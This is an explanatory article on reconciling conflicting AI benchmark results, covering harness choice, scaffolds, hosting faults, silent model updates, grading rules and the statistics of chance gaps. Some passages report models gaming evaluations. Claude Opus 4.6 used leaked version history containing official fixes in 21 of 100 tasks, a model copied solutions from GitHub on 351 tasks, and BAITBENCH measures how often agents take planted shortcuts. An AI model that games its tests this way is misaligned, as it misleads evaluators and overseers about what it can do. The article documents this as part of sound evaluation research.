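# Reconciling conflicting AI evaluation results across labs, harnesses and model versions

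## What does it mean for two AI evaluation results to conflict?

AI developers, independent laboratories and government institutes measure what an AI model can do by setting it tasks and counting how many it gets right. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is a benchmark. Evaluators often publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark, and readers have to decide whether the scores really contradict each other. LLaMA 65B, a language model that Meta released in February 2023, is an early and well-documented example. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reported scores for it, 63.7% and 48.8%, on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of knowledge across 57 subjects.

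The lower score came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that the company Hugging Face ran. Users noticed that its MMLU figures for the LLaMA models fell well below those in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's staff looked into it in 2023 and found the difference in the harness, the code that runs a benchmark and records the scores. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three harnesses that all used the same MMLU questions. Each put five worked examples ahead of every question. The prompts differed in small ways, such as whether the word "Question:" or "Choices:" appeared and whether an opening line named the subject. The larger difference lay in how each harness decided which answer the model had chosen:

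- The original code, from the Berkeley team that wrote MMLU, looked at the probabilities the model gave to the four letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. The model could score a point even if it would rather have produced some other word entirely.
- HELM, a harness from Stanford, took the model's most probable next word out of its whole vocabulary. Anything except the correct letter scored zero.
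- The EleutherAI harness, in the January 2023 version behind the leaderboard, compared the probabilities of the full answers, each letter followed by its text. The wording of an answer therefore affected its chances.

Hugging Face then ran all three on a set of models. Some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
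| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon 40B beats LLaMA 65B by about 4 points on the EleutherAI harness (last column) and loses to it by 7 or 8 in the other columns. Adding the same number of points to every model's harness score would not fix this, because the harness lowered the strong models' scores and raised the weak model's (blind guessing scores 25%).

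### The parts of an evaluation

MMLU needs little software around the model, but many newer benchmarks test agents, which work through a task in many steps. In these benchmarks, the model runs inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a control loop. The grader, which determines whether an answer is right, may be a text-matching rule, a suite of software tests, another AI model or a person. The setup is everything in an evaluation except the model: the scaffold, grader, prompt, tools, budget, hosting and harness.

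The word "harness" is ambiguous. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the "evaluation harness", which runs the test, from the "agent harness", which is the scaffold. Many sources from 2026 use "harness" alone to mean the scaffold.

Models also change while keeping the same name, so a score needs to be reported with the model version as well as the setup. In December 2024 OpenAI said that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. The following April the research organisation Epoch AI tested the released o3 and got about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that OpenAI's figure came from a prerelease version and that the number of problems in FrontierMath had since changed. OpenAI confirmed to the benchmark organisation ARC Prize that the public o3 was a different model from the preview ARC Prize had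 tested in December, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*.

### Four kinds of conflict

Two results can disagree because of chance, because conditions differed, because the evaluators measured different quantities under the same name, or because someone made a mistake. Each cause calls for a very different response.

Two results can conflict by chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that passes a task today may fail it tomorrow. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of one unchanged configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that require software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of that spread came from the grader, an AI model that wrote new marking criteria each time. Someone who saw only the best and worst runs would have found a 19-point conflict and might have looked for a cause in the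 settings, even though they were identical. More runs, more questions and an error bar help with this kind of conflict.

Two different scores for the same model can both be right if the test conditions differed. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares results tables from several companies that released models within a week of each other in September 2026. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Marie attributes gaps of this size to some mixture of benchmark revision, scaffold, tools, budgets and scoring. Both models scored more than 20 points higher in Meta's table and kept their order, which looks much more like a difference in setup than an error about one model. Publishing the two setups, and rerunning both models in one of them if the comparison matters, is more useful than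 averaging the scores, because the average would not correspond to any evaluation that anyone ran.

Two evaluation results can appear to conflict because they report different quantities under the same or similar names. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task, and an evaluator allows it three independent attempts. The chance that all three succeed, called pass^k with k = 3, is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Anthropic recommends pass^k where users need consistency and pass@k where one success is enough. If a table omits these labels, the two figures appear to contradict each other. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes the same confusion with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which different groups report per token, per word or per byte. More runs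 won't resolve such differences. Evaluators have to label each quantity and, where the data allow, convert one into the other.

An evaluation that contains a mistake should be corrected and rerun. For example, Hugging Face's leaderboard code for GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, treated a colon as the end of the model's answer. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, this unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models. The same post reports that outside groups had found errors in MMLU's answer key.

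The LLaMA case is hard to classify because it probably had two causes. Hugging Face presented the three harnesses as different ways of doing the same evaluation, which makes the conflict one of conditions. Users in a forum thread, *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, blamed a fault in how the EleutherAI harness split text into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. They said the fault lowered only LLaMA models' scores, and one user reported 63.7% for LLaMA 65B once it was fixed. The fault can't be the whole explanation, because the scores of Falcon and GPT-NeoX also differed between harnesses. Volunteers then rewrote the harness's MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face updated its leaderboard.

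Most conflicts go unnoticed because nobody has published a second result to compare with the first. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These multi-reporter cases are few and may not be typical, so the same rate can't be assumed for all scores.

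Agreement between results can also mislead, because one report may have copied its score from another. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models with downloadable weights and found that 22 had taken some or all of their comparison scores from other reports, while only 8 had rerun the rival models in a common setup. In a current example from Marie, Anthropic and Google both list Opus 5 at 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, while Meta lists it at 68.3%. Google copied its figure from Anthropic's announcement, so the two matching scores count as one result.

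### How large a gap can chance produce?

For a benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong, a short formula gives a first estimate. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in the score. About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of what the model would score on an endless supply of similar questions.

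GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions. At a score of 77%, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 71% to 83%. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on this benchmark with various prompts and sampling settings, and the averages ranged from 74% to 80%. The standard error of the gap between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is about 4.2 points. The 6-point gap is less than one and a half times that, so chance alone could explain it. Epoch AI also saw variation of this size when it repeated a single implementation, which is more direct evidence than any formula.

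On MMLU, by contrast, chance cannot account for a 15-point gap, because the test set has about 14,000 questions and the standard error is around 0.4 points.

The formula assumes that the questions are a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Chance then affects a score in two ways, through which questions the benchmark's makers happened to include and how the model happened to answer them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, therefore distinguishes accuracy on the fixed questions from accuracy on similar questions. For accuracy on the fixed questions, the simple formula gives too large an error because it includes variation from the choice of questions.

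This applies to the gpt-oss example, because every run used the same 198 questions. In Miller's example, question difficulty is spread evenly and two thirds of the variance comes from randomness in the model's answers. If that share held for GPQA-Diamond, the standard error of the gap between two single runs would drop from 4.2 points to about 3.5. A six-point gap would still fall inside the 95% range, but only just.

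The formula can also give a standard error that is too small. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this link between questions tripled the standard error on the DROP reading benchmark, from 0.44 to 1.34.

### Comparing question by question

The questions in a benchmark that are hard for one model are mostly hard for another, and comparing only the models' total scores ignores this. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the analogy of a school exam. If one pupil scored 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, the second may just have had an easier exam. The 10-point difference means more if both pupils took the same exam.

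A paired comparison takes the difference between the two models on each question and works out the standard error of those differences. In symbols, where Var is the variance of a model's scores across questions and Cov their covariance (how far the two models succeed and fail together),

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

and the standard error is the square root of this divided by *n*. Comparing totals leaves out the last term. The more two models agree about which questions are hard, the more that term takes off.

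Two hypothetical models answer 158 (80%) and 146 (74%) of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly. On totals alone, the gap of 12 questions is within the range of chance. If question-level results show that the models differed on only 20 questions, and the higher-scoring model answered 16 of them correctly, the standard error of the gap falls to 2.2 points and the 6-point gap is well outside that range. If the models had instead differed on 60 questions, split 36 to 24, the totals would be the same, but the standard error would be 3.9 points and the gap would be within the range of chance.

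HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 programming problems. According to Wang, when two models each solve about half of them, the smallest difference that a comparison of total scores can detect is 11 points. Pairing the models' results on each question lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The method also helps when two evaluators disagree about a single model. Comparing their results question by question shows where they differ. If each evaluator marked the model correct on about half of those questions, chance is a plausible explanation. If one evaluator marked it correct on nearly all of them, a person can read those answers to look for the cause. This requires results for each question, which evaluators rarely publish, as Batzner and colleagues note.

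### Who needs comparable results

Developers use scores to choose between designs and to advertise the outcome. Buyers use them to choose between products, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the readers of evaluation reports. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible, as *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes. That guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union. Under the guidance, evaluators should also check their early results against published ones and investigate substantial discrepancies. Whether a discrepancy is substantial depends on the standard error.

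Forecasters have the strictest requirements for the data. To measure how fast AI is improving, they need scores that stay comparable over years in which every model, most benchmarks and nearly every setup get replaced.

Climate scientists have long dealt with a similar problem. Since late 1978, weather satellites have measured the temperature of the atmosphere with microwave instruments. No single instrument has lasted the whole time, the instruments differ slightly, and the satellites' orbits drift. Rival teams combined the same raw measurements into long temperature series, got different rates of warming, and spent decades finding out why. The comparison with AI is limited because the air over a given place has one temperature at a given moment, whoever measures it, while a model's score depends partly on which setup people decide they care about.

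## How do prompts, scaffolds and model hosting change a score?

A test question passes through several layers of software before a model answers it. An evaluation package puts the question into a prompt. On agent benchmarks, a scaffold then adds tools and controls what the model sees at each step, while the agent's commands run on a computer with limited time and memory. The prompt goes through an API, an interface for sending requests between programs, to a company that runs the model on its servers and controls which version answers. Researchers have measured how much each of these layers can change a score.

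### The prompt and the evaluation package

GPQA-Diamond is a simple benchmark. Each item is a science question with four options and a prompt around them, but Epoch AI found that four widely used implementations all differ. They also set different temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks its words (at zero, it always picks the most probable one).

- EleutherAI's harness asks the model to think step by step and uses a temperature of 0 for models reached through an API.
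- OpenAI's simple-evals asks for a last line with "Answer:" and a letter, at a temperature of 0.5. Some models also get a system message, a standing instruction placed before the question.
- The code that OpenAI released with gpt-oss puts the question first and the instruction last, at a temperature of 1.0.
- Groq's openbench uses the simple-evals prompt and temperature, and always tells the model that it is a helpful assistant.

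These choices seem to matter little for a recent model: chance alone could explain the spread in gpt-oss's scores discussed in section 1.

Packages can disagree far more when they differ about what counts as the model's choice, as the three harnesses did for LLaMA. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, ran one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, through three packages: EleutherAI's harness, HELM and Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute maintains. The nominal settings were identical, with 300 questions, no worked examples, the most probable word every time and the same random seed. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and BBQ tests for social bias. The scores, in per cent:

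| Benchmark | EleutherAI harness | HELM | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0 | 61.7 | 67.7 |
| BBQ | not included | 91.0 | 68.3 |

On TruthfulQA, the EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of the full answers. HELM joined each answer to the question and ranked the results. Inspect labelled the options with letters and compared the letters' probabilities.

Each package also drew its own 300 questions, so some of the spread is due to chance. The 6-point gap between HELM and Inspect on TruthfulQA is about one and a half standard errors, so it may be chance alone. The 22-point gap between Inspect and the EleutherAI harness is more than five standard errors, and the 23-point gap on BBQ is about seven. Inspect's score was higher than HELM's on one benchmark and lower on the other, so no fixed correction would convert HELM scores into Inspect scores.

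Li and colleagues also varied the settings inside a single harness. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with four prompts, three sampling settings, three numbers of worked examples and two ways of determining the model's answer. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%. Reading the model's written answer instead of comparing the probabilities of the options changed the score by up to 47 points, so this setting alone can account for most of that range. When the researchers only compared probabilities, the three models kept the same order on TruthfulQA in all 12 configurations. On XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless requests, every possible ranking of the three models appeared in at least one configuration.

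These models are small, and the researchers compressed them to fit on consumer hardware, so the numbers don't apply to the leading models of 2026. In a more limited check of larger versions, with 32 and 34 billion parameters, the spread between settings nearly disappeared on three of the five benchmarks but stayed large on TruthfulQA and BBQ.

### The scaffold

An agent's score varies between runs even if nobody changes the scaffold. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues for agents to fix. The score of an unchanged configuration varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. If two scaffolds are compared on single runs, a gap between their scores therefore means little unless it is well above that range.

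Some gaps are much larger than that. Epoch AI reports that switching the scaffold changed the score on the same benchmark by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

A much-cited example comes from SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench from the data company Scale AI. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses "harness" to mean the scaffold, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in Scale's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The figures come from Morph (2026), a company that sells tools for coding agents. Scale's margin of error for the lower score is ±3.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 9.5-point gap.

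The scaffold may not explain all of the difference in scores. Morph points out that some entries on Scale's own leaderboard had a limit of 50 turns and others 250. Two scaffolds can also produce different scores because one of them lets the agent find the answer. In March 2026 a user of mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold, reported that the test environments contained each project's full version history, including the official fix. Claude Opus 4.6 exploited this in 21 of 100 sampled tasks. An older scaffold, SWE-agent, hid the history folder from the agent's file listings.

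*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) tested ten models in five scaffolds on 420 office tasks written in Chinese, such as finding a department head's email account and switching on an out-of-office message. Each model ran in each scaffold twice, once with every tool description in view and once with a search function for finding tools. This gives 20 comparisons of the five scaffolds with the same model, tasks and tools. The median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 8.6 points, and the gaps ranged from 3.5 to 15.4.

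Liu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, which inflates these gaps. If all five scaffolds were equally good, chance alone would separate the best and worst of five runs by up to about 5 points on average, given 420 tasks and scores near 68%. The median gap of 8.6 points is clearly larger than that, but not all of it can be attributed to the scaffold. How the tools were presented had no consistent effect. Search beat the full list by a median of 1.1 points, but individual differences ranged from 9.6 points worse to 11.2 points better.

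Zhang and colleagues make the strongest claim about scaffolds, that on long tasks they often matter more than the choice between comparable leading models. They ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points.

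The study's design makes that result more likely. The researchers picked three models with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard, and built scaffolds that ranged from one without any retries or checks to one with self-checking, error detection and the ability to return to an earlier state. With 100 tasks and two runs, chance could also produce gaps of up to about 8 points, so the reported changes in model ranking between scaffolds are weak evidence. The 13-point gain for GLM-5.1 is stronger evidence. It shows that a bare scaffold can lower a capable model's score, which is a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

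The largest gaps in the literature fit this narrower claim. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, in which models attempted 50 software tasks in a specialised coding scaffold and in a general-purpose one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in the specialised scaffold and 34% in the general one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

Small samples can also produce large gaps. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing one scaffold option lowered GPT-4o's score on tau-bench, a customer service benchmark, from 66.7% to 40.0%. The comparison used 15 tasks, so the difference is four tasks, and the paper reports single-trial noise of 13 points.

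#### Comparisons that found small differences

Newer and larger comparisons have found much smaller effects. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired or removed faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro and then ran three open models in three scaffolds on all 642 remaining tasks. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The percentage of tasks solved:

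| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The best and worst scaffolds were 0.9 points apart for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for differences, so the 51 hardest tasks are a better test. On those, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 tasks in every scaffold, Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45, and Inkling solved between 21 and 32. The 100% limit may have hidden some of the effect for Inkling, but it can't explain why GLM-5.3's score hardly changed.

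Dan and colleagues also report that the scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with only 2.7% for the choice of model. Nearly all the rest came from task difficulty and differences between runs.

The scaffold had a much bigger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens for each solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent. Morph describes a similar result from a team at the Belgian research centre imec, which ran 64 SWE-bench Pro tasks in September 2026. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32 or 33 of them in each of three scaffolds, but computing cost $22.80 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and $45.00 in the other two.

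The choice of scaffold does not always make a large difference on long tasks either. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's simple scaffolds, which readers often suspected of understating the models' abilities, with the companies' own products. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's scaffold for GPT-5 in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

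Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro but showed no measurable gain on METR's tasks. The two comparisons used different tasks and different baseline scaffolds. METR's simple scaffold lets the model act, see the result and act again, with a budget of 8 million tokens, which may already be enough for the model to do as well as it does in Claude Code. METR also notes that its tasks run without a human, while people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

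Changing the scaffold can also make no significant difference to measured behaviour. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measures how often agents take planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks. When two models moved from their own companies' scaffolds to a shared one, the rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% for GPT-5.4 and fell from 71.1% to 67.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but neither change was significant.

Studies disagree partly because model rankings depend more on the scaffold in some benchmarks than in others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and estimated how closely the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree, with 1 meaning complete agreement. The estimate was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, and 0.15 for Online-Mind2Web, which tests them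 on live websites. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had been run in only two or three scaffolds. The plausible range for Online-Mind2Web is from almost 0 to 0.58.

### The computer the agent works on

Evaluators choose the computing resources a coding agent runs on, and that choice can change its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap between the setups with the most and the least resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The makers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set the time, processors and memory for each task in version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then looked for a reasonable setting that left the scores unchanged. Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

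Time limits matter only if agents reach them. In the tests by Dan and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash hit the 50-minute limit on 78 of 642 tasks, but 65 of those runs still passed on the work finished by then. More time could have raised its score by at most about 2 percentage points.

Internet access can change a score by more than most of the scaffold effects above. Before Dan and colleagues closed the network, they found that a leading model had copied official solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks counted as solved. Only 237 of those tasks still counted as solved once they blocked GitHub. The 114 lost tasks make up almost 16% of the original 731-task benchmark.

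Sometimes part of a benchmark will not run. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. Dan and colleagues had to patch some of their test environments before Pi and OpenCode would install. An evaluator who missed the installation failures could easily have recorded those tasks as failures of the model.

### The API and the company that hosts the model

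Many companies offer access to their models through OpenAI's Chat Completions format so that evaluators can use the same code for every model. Using this format can lower a model's score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses format. MiniMax reported a difference of 23 points on tau-bench between its own format and Chat Completions. Both figures come from the developers, who have an interest in evaluators using their preferred format.

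For open models, evaluators also have to choose a host. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and dozens of companies rent out access to the same ones. Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, keeping everything else the same and averaging four runs. Scores differed between hosts for every model. Epoch AI traced the differences to several faults:

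- Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived.
- Some returned empty answers, or cut answers off before they had reached the token limit.
- Others applied a lower token limit than they advertised, so the model ran out of space before it had finished its reasoning.
- Amazon's service did not receive the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason when requests came through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The model scored the same at low, medium and high effort.

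Epoch AI excluded hosts whose stated token limits were too low. Testing gpt-oss 120B properly on GPQA-Diamond requires more than 32,000 tokens, and several hosts allow fewer.

Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. Under that rule, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly scores 72% if its host fails on a tenth of them. The score therefore reflects the host's reliability as well as the model's accuracy. For its public results, Epoch AI normally clears such errors before reporting a score. Evaluators who do not check for them will report the lower score as the model's own.

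Hosting faults affected new models most. Hosts served GLM-4.6, then a recent release, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Independent evaluators want to test a model as soon as it appears, so they often test it when hosting faults are most common.

Hosts can change a model's answers even when every request succeeds. Many quantise the model, storing its weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper and faster to run. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B and lists scores from 41.5% to 51.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. It attributes the spread to faster versions that use 8-bit numbers. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a single run has a standard error of about 9 points, and a gap of this size needs many repeated runs to be convincing.

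The inference engine, the program that runs the model on the server, can also change a score. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B scored ten points lower on GSM8K's school mathematics problems in the engine Ollama than in the reference engine. The models kept the same order in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, but their scores were far apart, so this is weak evidence about models with similar scores. The engines also disagreed on individual questions more often than the difference in total scores shows, because changes from wrong to right partly offset changes from right to wrong.

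It is hard to tell from outside whether a host has degraded a model. *DiFR* (2025) compares the output of five public services for Llama 3.1 8B with that of a reference copy, token by token. Only some matched it closely. Heavy quantisation could cause a mismatch, but so could a harmless difference in how the service formats the conversation.

### Models that change under the same name

An evaluator can repeat a test with the same package, scaffold and host and still get a different result if the company has changed the model. OpenAI confirmed that the public o3 differed from its preview, but companies often don't announce such changes.

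*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues ran ChatGPT-5 through the same long conversations twice, two months apart. Both runs used the same model name, which OpenAI can point at an updated version without notice. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between the runs, so either result alone would have been misleading about the model in the other month.

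Many companies therefore also offer dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) casts doubt on one of them. It repeated one experiment on the 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with eight runs in May 2026 and eight in June. The measured strength of coupling between an AI evaluator and the agents it judged averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, which is too strong, because a fault in the experiment's software or a change in how the API returned its answers could also produce eight exact zeros. OpenAI has not confirmed an update.

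Continuous monitoring gives better evidence that services change without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 services from 10 companies over more than four months. Each check requested a single token and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible choices. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something behind the service has changed. Monitoring one service this way costs about 14 cents a year. The study found that undisclosed changes were common for both open and closed models. It detected nine changes across the 14 services it monitored at the host Fireworks, or about two per service per year.

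A shift in probabilities does not always change a benchmark score, since it may come from a new engine or new hardware that leaves accuracy almost the same. But evaluators can use the shift as a signal to rerun a test. Such shifts also matter for regulation. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model described in a company's compliance documents may no longer be the one its customers receive.

### When does the setup matter most?

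With so many ways for a score to shift, one might expect developers and independent testers to disagree all the time. On GPQA-Diamond they do not. Epoch AI compared the scores that developers published for eight leading models with the results of its own runs. (Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company endorsed.)

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
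|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. For any single model, the test would probably miss an exaggeration of 3 or 4 points, because the standard errors are nearly that large. Across all eight comparisons, the developers' scores average 0.7 points higher, with a standard error of about 1 point, so there is no sign of systematic inflation. The table covers one model per company on one benchmark and includes no agent tasks.

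The setup has few ways to affect a GPQA-Diamond score, because the model reads one question and picks one letter, without tools or a scaffold. Most recent models are also reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Older models often needed to be told to think step by step, which is probably one reason prompt wording used to matter more.

An agent task can take dozens of steps, so small differences in the reliability of each step compound. Suppose a task needs 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the agent completes the task in 36% of attempts (0.98⁵⁰). If a better error message or search tool raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the agent completes it in 61%, whereas the same improvement would raise the score on a single-step test by only one point.

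Real agents can notice and fix their mistakes, so they are less sensitive than this calculation suggests. This may also be why GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each did about equally well in very different scaffolds. For such models, the setup matters mainly when it lacks something they need, such as a suitable tool, enough tokens to finish or a host that returns complete answers.

A model's general strength is a poor guide to how much its score will change between scaffolds. Epoch AI concludes that scaffolds affect weaker models most, and Inkling, the weakest of the three models that Dan and colleagues compared, fits that pattern. But Kimi K2.6, which had the lowest median score of the ten models in *OfficePrism*, does not. With tool search, its scores in five scaffolds differed by at most 3.5 points, the smallest gap in the study. Evaluators therefore need to run a model in at least two scaffolds to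 measure how much its score changes.

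## How much can the grader change a score?

Two evaluators can collect identical answers from a model and still publish different scores if they grade those answers differently. Each of the four kinds of grader makes its own mistakes:

- A text-matching rule searches the response for an expected string, such as "Answer: C". It gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, give the example of a model that writes ½ where the answer key has 0.5.
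- A test suite runs the model's code, or inspects what an agent leaves behind in a file or database. It rejects correct work if it checks for a detail that the task never mentioned, a fault that OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists under unfair scoring. It accepts bad work if the agent finds a way to pass without doing the task.
- An AI judge is a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. It can read free-form text, but it has biases, and its verdicts can change when a newer version replaces it.
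- Human reviewers can spot problems that nobody planned for, but they are slow and sometimes disagree.

### How three packages grade one hedged answer

Masters and colleagues read the code of three evaluation packages to see how each would treat a hedged answer to a GPQA question. Suppose the correct option is B, and the model writes that B is most likely but it can't rule out C.

- OpenAI's simple-evals searches the text for "Answer:" followed by a letter. It finds none, gives zero and keeps the question in the total.
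- Hugging Face's lighteval also gives zero. It treats an empty response the same way, even if the response is empty because a content filter blocked it or the API kept failing.
- The EleutherAI harness, in the versions of GPQA that compare probabilities, asks for no text at all. It checks which of the four options the model considers most probable, so a model that leans towards B gets the point.

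Masters and colleagues overstate the difference when they describe this as three different accuracies from the same reasoning. Two of the packages agree, and the EleutherAI harness never reads the hedged text. The real disagreement is over whether the model must commit to the right answer or only lean towards it. Hedging also seems to matter little on GPQA. When the researchers applied different extraction rules to stored answers, the score moved by only 1 percentage point.

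A different rule can reward hedging. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, simple-evals labels a response "not attempted" if it can't extract a verdict, and one of its scores counts only attempted questions. Suppose a model gets 40 questions right, gets 20 wrong, and hedges on 40. It scores 40% on all questions and 67% on those it attempted. Either figure is useful, but only if the report specifies which one it gives.

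### Failed and unfinished runs

Graders also need a rule for runs that produce nothing to grade. Masters and colleagues traced what four packages would do if a SWE-bench run timed out during testing. The official SWE-bench code counts the run as a failure. The verifiers package may retry the run, which may then pass. With SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent, the task can be missing from the submitted answers, which makes the total smaller.

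Missing runs change a score noticeably only when there are many of them. If an agent solves 250 of 500 tasks and 50 of the other 250 runs crash, it scores 50% if the crashes count as failures and 56% if they are excluded.

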